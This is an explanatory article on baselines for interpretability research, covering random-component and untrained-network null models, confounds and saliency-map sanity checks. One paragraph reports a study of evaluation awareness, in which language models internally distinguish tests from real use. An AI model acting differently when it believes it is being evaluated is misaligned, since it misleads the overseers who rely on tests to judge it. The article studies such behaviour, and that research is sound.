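# Baseline comparisons for interpretability: random components, word-frequency confounds and input-times-gradient

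## What is a baseline in interpretability, and what can it rule out?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A large language model's internal rules come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights, rather than from a programmer. A researcher who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer therefore has to work backwards from the weights. The result is usually a claim about some part of the network, for example that one neuron responds to French text or that a pattern of activity tracks whether a film review is positive.

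A baseline is a simpler or deliberately uninformative procedure whose score an interpretability result has to beat. It serves the same purpose as the placebo in a drug trial. Some patients recover on a placebo too, so recoveries among patients who took the drug are weak evidence that it works until we compare the two groups.

Interpretability researchers adopted this habit rather late. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that hypotheses in the field often lacked a concrete null outcome. One of their two case studies was the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues had reset all of a network's weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector,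 an image filter that uses no trained network.

### From tokens to activations

Most of the findings at issue concern transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks each token up in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there on, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each position in the text has a residual stream: a running total that starts out as the embedding and to which every layer adds something. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

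$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(X), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the stream at one position, and $X$ is the streams at that position and all earlier ones. The attention term is a sum over attention heads. Each head gives every available position a weight, takes a weighted sum of the streams there, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This lets the word "it" pick up information from a noun ten words back. The feed-forward term works on one position at a time and is a sum over neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and uses it to scale its own fixed output vector. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

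Activations are the values the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with each input, while the weights stay the same. "Component" means any internal part of the network that a finding is about.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A direction is a particular combination of all the numbers in an activation vector. Much research therefore looks for directions instead of neurons.

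### The tools, and how researchers score them

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to read some property off a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on positive and negative reviews, saves the activations, trains the classifier on them and tests it on reviews held back from training. The probe can be scored by accuracy or by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the probe ranks 82% of these pairs correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses AUROC, which it calls AUC, because the score does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

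Probes need labels, so they can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a dictionary trained to reconstruct an activation accurately as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. A language model then reads the passages where a latent fires most strongly and writes a description of it. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use the description alone to predict where the latent will fire. All of this takes a lot of computation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method requires a separate small network for every layer interpreted, typically with more parameters than the layer itself.

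Attribution methods give each input word or component a score for how much it contributed to an output. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a value changes. Input times gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, which requires one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients averages many gradients along a path from an "empty" input to the real one.

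Most papers call that empty starting point the "baseline", but the word also means a result that a method has to outperform. Leavitt and Morcos use it for a null hypothesis in one paragraph and for a control image in the next. Calling the starting point a "reference input" avoids the ambiguity.

Gradient attribution estimates what would happen if a component changed, while ablation actually changes it. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the network and looks at the output. To use another input, one might copy activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a prompt about the capital of France, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The choice of replacement matters because zeroing can put the network in a state that it never reaches on real text, and some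 of the damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from losing the component.

Ablation is also the usual test for a circuit, a subset of components that a researcher holds responsible for some behaviour. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how closely the remainder reproduces what the whole model does, which is the circuit's faithfulness. More generally, faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what the network actually computes, as measured by a stated test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that, in mechanistic interpretability, a method counts as faithful if interventions confirm that the features it highlights are causally linked to the behaviour. The details of the test can change the result. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and others in which a circuit's measured faithfulness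 depended on how the experimenters carried out the ablation.

### Why a score on its own proves little

Most findings take the form "component C represents, or causes, property P", with a score S as evidence. The score might be a probe's accuracy, an auto-interpretability score or a circuit's faithfulness. To judge whether a high S supports the claim, the reader needs to know what S would have been if the claim were false.

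The best-known cautionary example comes from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. They found spots in the fish whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a version for language models. The experiment took BERT, an older language model, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. By the template, then, BERT represents sentiment at every layer. The experiment next repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights and computed a p-value for each layer:

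$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the real network, $T_b$ is its score on random copy $b$, and $B$ is the number of copies. The fraction is small only if few random copies do as well as the trained model. The trained BERT was not statistically distinguishable from the random copies at any layer, although its advantage grew towards the later layers. Just 20 random copies are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, slightly under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

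A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because random weights still turn different words into different vectors, and the probe can learn which vectors go with "awful" and which with "superb". BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, but so do those of the random copies. The experiment therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that BERT's training put the information there, which a reader would naturally conclude from the probe's accuracy.

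Scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their SAEs at or near random values and still got an auto-interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.87 whether an SAE has learned the network's own features.

### Four comparisons and their rival explanations

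A baseline is useful insofar as it represents a specific way the claim could be false. Four of these ways are common.

One alternative explanation for an interpretability result is that any part of the network would have produced it. To test this, the researcher applies the same procedure to components drawn at random from the same network, ideally from the same layer and in the same number. Sharkey and colleagues note that if one picks an arbitrary direction in activation space and reads the inputs that activate it most, one can often find a plausible story about what it "means".

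The result may instead come from the method or the data, not from anything the network learned. Testing this requires a null model, a system built to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the untrained BERTs above. Null models vary in strength, and each isolates something different. Another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in a small model, Pythia-160m. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the last few layers. So the trained layers add some geographic information, but much of what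 the probes used was already in the word embeddings. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, all of their accuracy would have seemed to come from the layers.

A third possibility is that the component tracks a surface property that accompanies P. A latent that fires on angry letters may be responding to exclamation marks, and a neuron that fires on technical prose may be responding to rare words. A confound is a property that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron for "doctor" and a neuron for "male" would behave identically on that data, so no score computed from it could distinguish them. For text, a natural check is to measure how well word identity or word frequency alone predicts P, for instance with a bag-of-words classifier, which receives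 only a text's word counts. Another is to test the component on examples that keep the words fixed and vary P.

The last comparison is with a method that does the same job with less computation, such as logistic regression on the raw activations instead of an SAE, or input times gradient instead of integrated gradients. The rival hypothesis here is that the extra computation was unnecessary. Sharkey and colleagues rank fair comparisons of this kind, on real tasks that were not cherry-picked, as the strongest evidence for an interpretability tool.

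Each comparison rules out only one alternative explanation. A probe can beat a hundred random-network baselines and still rely on vocabulary. Even passing all four comparisons doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right, as a toy network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Ablating B to zero leaves the output correct, so the circuit made up of A alone earns perfect faithfulness, as does the circuit made up of B alone. If the network also had a thousand inert nodes, A would beat almost any node picked at random, but it would still be wrong to say that A is where the network does the computation. Telling the candidates apart takes a further intervention, such as forcing A to 1 while the input is 0, which makes the real network output 1 where the B-only circuit predicts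 0.

### Whether a finding is real, and whether the method was worth it

Comparisons with random components, untrained networks and word counts help test whether a finding is real. Comparing against a method that uses less compute mostly tests whether the more demanding method was needed to get the finding. A finding can easily be real even if the more demanding method wasn't needed.

In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues studied an SAE latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so it was not a detector of machine writing, but it led the researchers to check how the texts ended. They found a real flaw in the dataset. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which anyone can confirm by counting final characters. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic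 regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it was also most active on punctuation, so they could have discovered the flaw without the SAE.

The SAE can still be useful despite that result. Someone else had already trained and published it, so reusing it takes much less work than training a new one. In a second dataset, of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, another latent helped identify sentences whose labels looked wrong. A panel of three language models then disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression could also flag the suspect sentences and was about as accurate as the latent across all the corrected labels, but the latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

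## Do the chosen components do better than randomly chosen ones?

Removing almost any part of a neural network does some damage, and a probe can extract some information from almost any group of neurons. So we need to compare the chosen components with random ones from the same network. For example, if a model gets worse at a task without five particular attention heads, we need to know how much worse it gets without five random heads.

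### The test, step by step

1. Fix the statistic in advance, for example the drop in the log-probability of the right answer after ablation.
2. Compute it for the chosen components.
3. Draw $B$ random sets of the same size and compute it for each of them.
4. Count the draws that are at least as extreme as the chosen set, call that number $k$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

This is the formula from the BERT experiment, except that each draw is a random part of the trained network instead of a whole random network.

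Suppose a model has 144 heads, and a researcher believes that five of them copy names from earlier in the text. The researcher ablates the five and records the damage, then does the same for 999 random sets of five. Twelve of those sets do at least as much damage, so $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. But four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where ablating any head in this model tends to hurt. The researcher therefore draws another 999 random sets, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. Of these, 140 do at least as much damage, so $p = 141/1000 = 0.141$. The damage from ablating the chosen heads is unusually large compared with heads drawn from the whole model, but not compared with heads drawn from the same layers.

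The 1 in the formula stands for the chosen set itself. If that set were a random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ sets, so it would come first by luck with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible p-value. Many people leave the 1 out and report $k/B$, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example from genetics. With 1,000 random shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. No later correction can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

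### What to match

Each property on which the random components match the chosen ones removes one dull explanation for the difference.

Matching by layer rules out the explanation that the chosen components only look important because they sit in the layers where damage is greatest. Matching by activation size rules out the explanation that they only have large outputs. Zeroing a head that adds a long vector to the residual stream disturbs later layers more than zeroing one that adds a short vector, whatever the vectors mean. Matching by firing rate matters most for neurons and SAE latents. A latent that fires on a third of all tokens can affect far more test inputs than one that fires on one token in ten thousand, so it will usually look more important when effects are averaged across inputs.

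Matching can also hide part of a real effect, for example when a head works by writing a large vector and the controls are chosen to have equally large outputs. In the invented example, the five heads may still matter for copying names, even though the layer-matched ablation result doesn't distinguish them from other heads in the same layers. Both the matched and unmatched comparisons are usually worth reporting.

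### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

Suppose all 144 heads were equally unimportant. On any batch of prompts, noise would still make some look more important than others. If a researcher picked the five that looked most important and compared them with random sets on the same batch, the five would beat nearly every random set, and the p-value would be tiny, because only the five were selected for their scores on that batch. Choosing the components on one dataset and running the comparison on another avoids this problem.

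*ObserverBench* (2026) compared chosen attention heads with closely matched controls. It ranked 784 heads by how strongly each attended to a target value rather than to distractors, ablated only the top 32 on one bank of prompts, and kept eight. It then paired each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that had similar attention specificity and output size, selecting the controls without looking at their effects. On 256 new prompts, ablating the chosen heads lowered the benchmark's output margin much more than ablating the controls.

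Testing many components at once remains a problem even with separate data. If a researcher tests each of 16,000 SAE latents at the 0.05 level, about 800 will pass by chance even if none has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000003 here. The smallest possible p-value with $B$ random draws is $1/(B+1)$, so each latent would need at least 319,999 draws to have any chance of passing. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, is less strict.

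Another approach is to compare maxima. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for latents that were more active on one group of inputs than on another. The largest difference for any latent was 31.55. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the researchers shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all latents each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. Because every shuffle repeats the whole search, the comparison accounts for the number of latents searched.

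### Random circuits

A circuit is harder to test than a set of heads because it also includes the connections between components (edges). Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at formal tests of circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six circuits, two of which were synthetic. These two were in small transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier research on trained models. One, in GPT-2 small, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Another, in the same model, predicts a later year for the end of a war that began in 1973. The remaining two, in toy models, continue a repeated sequence and fill in variable names in Python documentation.

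The main test compared the published circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had enough edges. The score was the number of random circuits that were less faithful to the full model than the published one. To pass, the published circuit had to be better than 90% of random circuits at the 0.05 significance level, a stricter test than rejecting the null hypothesis that it is like a random circuit. By the binomial distribution, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100.

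The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. Even a random circuit that large can miss an edge that the task needs, and Shi and colleagues found that a random circuit's chance of matching the published circuit roughly followed its chance of containing that circuit. The two circuits from toy models beat random circuits 30% of the model's size.

The evidence for the circuits was weaker when the researchers knocked them out. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size built from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could also include parts of the published circuit, knocking out the Python documentation circuit was no longer clearly more damaging than knocking out a random one. For the two GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit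 alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

They also used random edges to look for unnecessary edges in the circuits. To measure how much an unnecessary edge matters, they added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change. Many edges in the GPT-2 circuits mattered no more than that. About half of the edges in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. So a circuit can be much better than random and still be far from a minimal description of what the network does.

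### Recent tests on attention heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran the full procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model saw four words and then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang measured log-probability rather than accuracy, partly because the model's accuracy on the comparison task, simple addition, was already 0%, so every ablation would have looked harmless by that measure.

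Huang ablated each head separately, chose the five with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Ablating a random head lowered the log-probability by 0.029 on average. Four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, and matching the random heads to the chosen ones by layer raised the random average to 0.051. None of the 1,000 unmatched draws or the 1,000 matched draws reached 0.412, so $p = 1/1001$ in both cases.

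The heads might still matter for everything the model does, not just copying, so Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, with $p = 0.078$. In a larger rerun, $p$ rose to 0.274. This is weak evidence that the heads matter especially for copying, though there is strong evidence that they matter for it. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass this second test.

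The number of random sets drawn can matter as much as how closely they match the chosen components. Several research groups had looked for heads that attend to the part of an image relevant to a question. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used different search settings to produce 12 sets of 100 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They forced each set to attend to one picture in a grid of four and measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right picture than to a wrong one.

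Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84 on this measure. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with a single random set, which is very weak evidence given this much spread. By the formula above, one draw can't give a p-value below 0.5. At the steering strength used in earlier work, none of the 12 sets did significantly better than its layer-matched controls, though a small pilot suggested that several sets do better than their controls with weaker steering. Four of the sets beat all 20 of their controls when the controls also attended to images by a similar amount.

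Blocking the heads from attending to the image gave a much clearer result. For two of the sets, the probability of the right answer fell by about 0.12, while the average drop over 250 random sets was close to zero. These effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Only these two sets remained significant after Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11 and so on. But the other ten had only 20 random draws each, so their p-values couldn't go below $1/21$, or 0.048, which is too high to pass the correction. Some of them beat all 20 of their random sets, so we can't conclude from the corrected p-values that they had no effect.

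### Is the ranking good, or the probe?

Random selection is also useful for judging methods that rank neurons by how much they reveal about some property. Researchers usually train a probe, rank the neurons by their importance to that probe, and then test how accurate the same probe is with only the top few. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that the accuracy may be high because the ranking found the right neurons, or because the probe does well with almost any neurons.

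To separate the two, they gave each of two probes seven rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. Three rankings came from different methods, three were those rankings reversed, and one was random. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half, the proper rankings did better than the random one, and the random one did better than the reversed ones. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own best ranking.

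In those cases, comparing the two complete methods would have wrongly credited the winner with finding better neurons, when it only had a better probe. A fair comparison keeps the probe the same and changes only the neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the methods' rankings generally beat the random one, so the methods had found informative neurons.

Random selection also gives a baseline for how much two rankings agree. Two random selections of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13. For grammatical number, the top 100 neurons in Spanish and the top 100 in French shared 70 under one of the methods, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

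### Random directions

When the finding is a direction in activation space, the control is a random direction. For steering, the random vector needs to be the same length as the original, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) derived a set of axes for words from brain recordings of 12 people listening to stories. One axis tracked how common a word is, as expected, since word frequency was among the inputs used to build it. Andric translated this axis into a direction in the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, and pushed the model both ways along it. This moved the generated text by 0.545 standard deviations on the axis ($p = 0.001$), while a random direction with the same prompts and strengths moved it by −0.02 ($p = 0.88$).

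These p-values compare each shift with no shift at all. To compare the brain axis with a population of random directions, Andric would have needed many random runs rather than one. The brain axis also had a weaker effect than a simple steering direction that requires no brain data, the average activation for common words minus the average for rare words. This simple direction moved word frequency in the text by 1.67 standard deviations, against 0.92 for the brain axis. The brain axis did make the text slightly more fluent by the usual measure, while the simple direction had no clear effect on fluency.

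*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reads activations along a chosen direction to study whether models internally distinguish a test from ordinary use. The direction is the average difference in activations within 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was apparently talking to a real user or an evaluator. In all six models, this direction separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

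Random directions would have averaged an AUROC of 0.5 in any case, because reversing a direction turns 0.7 into 0.3 and a random draw is equally likely to point either way. The comparison therefore depends on how far individual random directions fall from 0.5, and Heidari and colleagues report that they stayed close to it. This is good evidence that the chosen direction is special, but it doesn't establish that the direction responds to testing itself, since the benchmark questions also differed from the conversations in topic, style and length.

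The same control was more damaging to another possible finding. The researchers checked whether prompts that looked more test-like along the direction also led the model to write that it was being tested. The highest correlation in any model was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions reached 0.134. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the real one. Without the control, a reader might have taken these correlations for a weak but real link. Steering the models along the direction did make them mention being tested more often, but the researchers list random directions as a control only for the reading experiments.

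### Why random components are a weak opponent

Almost any informed choice beats a random one. In Huang's experiment, the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974. With a ranking that stable, the top five heads were almost certain to beat random sets on the second half. As most people would have expected, the test confirmed that some heads reliably matter more than others for this task.

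Random circuits can be an even weaker baseline. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), random circuits with as many edges as the real ones scored between 0 and 0.004 on a grammar task in five models, so even a very poor circuit could have beaten them.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for SAE latents in Llama-3-8B that reveal whether a word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech, and selected 498 out of roughly 130,000. A classifier that saw only these latents was right 87% of the time, compared with 24% for randomly chosen latents. Part of that gap probably comes from firing rates, since a random handful of latents will often all be inactive on a given word and give the classifier no information. A classifier trained on the model's raw word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 88%.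 The selected latents are more informative than random ones, but the information was available without the SAE. Bondielli and colleagues accept this and argue that the SAE is useful for showing where the information is.

A stronger baseline than random selection is an alternative that someone might seriously have chosen. Kadir and Sonntag also tried the 100 heads that pay the most attention to images. Blocking those heads' attention to the image had no measurable effect on the answer, so high attention to images doesn't by itself explain the result for their two best sets. For directions, a researcher can shuffle the labels and derive a new direction by the same method. A purely random direction is easy to beat because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything of interest.

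Random draws also can't reveal a faulty intervention, because the fault affects the chosen and the random components alike. Huang found such a fault in existing code that was supposed to zero a single head but instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads. The faulty and corrected versions had no heads in common among their top five.

### When a real mechanism looks unimportant

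The comparison can also miss a component that matters. If two heads do the same job, like nodes A and B in the toy network described earlier, ablating only one of them changes nothing, so a head that performs the task looks no better than a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this "hydra effect", in which other pathways make up for the missing part, as one reason why ablations can leave behaviour unchanged. The effect may also partly explain a well-known result that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts. In 2019 Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made very little difference.

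Ablating components in groups can help, if the researcher happens to group the right ones. Another option is to change the information a component carries instead of removing it. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, zeroing 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer usually had no effect on the model's predictions, and the proper rankings did no better than random ones. For Spanish gender, zeroing 50 highly ranked neurons in an early layer caused errors in only 1% of predictions. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards their average values for the opposite gender raised the error rate to 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model chose the right word in the wrong gender.

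## What does the same method find in an untrained network?

Comparing a component with random ones from the same model can't show whether training produced a finding, because the random components were trained too. To test this, the researcher gives a copy of the model random weights, repeats the entire analysis on the copy and compares the results. If the analysis uses a probe or an SAE, the researcher has to train a new one on the copy's activations, with the same data and settings. A probe trained on the original model would fail on the copy simply because the activations are different. With enough random copies, the researcher can calculate a p-value using the formula from the previous section.

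### What to randomise and what to keep

A random network still has an architecture, and it may keep other things as well. What it keeps determines which question the test answers.

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Goes back to the weights from before training | Architecture, starting size of the weights | Would the method have found this before any training? |
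| Draws new weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Architecture, size of the trained weights | Does the pattern of the weights matter, or only their size? |
| Randomises the layers but not the embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomises a single layer | Every other layer | Does the finding depend on this layer? |
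| Uses a checkpoint from early in training | Whatever the model had learned by then | When did the finding appear? |
| Rotates the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations | Is the finding about particular neurons? |
| Trains a network on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, a good fit to the training data | Does the finding depend on the real link between inputs and labels? |

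Training usually changes both the size and the pattern of the weights, so a trained network can differ from its untrained version just because its activations are larger. Giving the random weights the same mean and variance as the trained weights removes most of that difference. Keeping the trained embeddings in the random network makes the test stricter. In the experiment on place names, for example, the embeddings alone contained much of the geographic information.

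Random rotation is a useful baseline for only some claims. A linear probe does equally well on rotated activations, because rotating its weights to match gives the same outputs. But if the claim is that one neuron responds to French text, a random rotation should destroy the effect by mixing that neuron with all the others. Rotation also takes little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several of these null models take no more compute than a single forward pass.

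### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early use of the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used a large image classifier, Inception v3, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights were left, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. To compare the maps, they ranked the pixels by importance and correlated the rankings, both with and without the signs of the scores.

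The plain gradient changed with the weights, so it passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the correlation with the original maps also showed some similarity when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

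A linear model makes it clear why. If the output is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is just $w$, and input times gradient gives pixel $i$ the score

$$x_i w_i$$

Replacing $w$ with random numbers turns the gradient into white noise. The sign of each score comes from $w_i$, so the correlation with signs disappears. The size of the product, $|x_i w_i|$, still tends to be large where the pixel is bright, and it is exactly zero where the pixel is zero. The map of a white digit on a black background will therefore have the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this on photographs by leaving out the network and multiplying each image by two unrelated random vectors, and the image dominated both products.

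The architecture can also produce a sensible-looking map. In a network with one layer of small random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge shows up in the map.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only have memorised the labels, since they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer.

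### Can a good method fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a good map of a random network might well do the same, because the network has nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns.

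Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map was known and a random network would not be expected to produce it. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In a second task, each image put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks and gave clearly different maps for the random ones. They judged example maps by eye, which is weak evidence but enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. They concluded that the test, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish between methods.

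Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of how alike two maps are, structural similarity, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The maps look completely different before and after randomisation, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

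Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the larger activations' contribution is positive, the smaller activations' contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly alter the output, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

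To check the rankings, Binder and colleagues blurred the image patches that each method scored highest and measured how much worse the classifier's prediction got. On 1,000 images, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, despite its poor results under randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Binder and some of the co-authors had helped to invent, also did substantially better than those three. Blurring creates unnatural images, so this test is imperfect too.

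Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does, but they recommend randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test of whether the weights affect the map at all. Some researchers still infer more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image model layer by layer, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as evidence that they highlight what the model uses. A large change doesn't show this, because random noise would have changed at least as much.

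### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

For language models, the most thorough use of the test is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each:

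- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector as its embedding

In the control, the word "bank" has a different vector each time it appears, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text.

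The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, here 32. Each had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions and was trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, write descriptions of them. They scored the descriptions by "fuzzing", with the score given as an AUROC. In fuzzing, Llama received passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the marked tokens really activated the latent.

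The gap between trained and random models seems to shrink as models grow. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained model and all three random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. At 70 million, the random models scored lower than the trained one, though their curves still looked fairly similar. Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 Bricken and others found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers.

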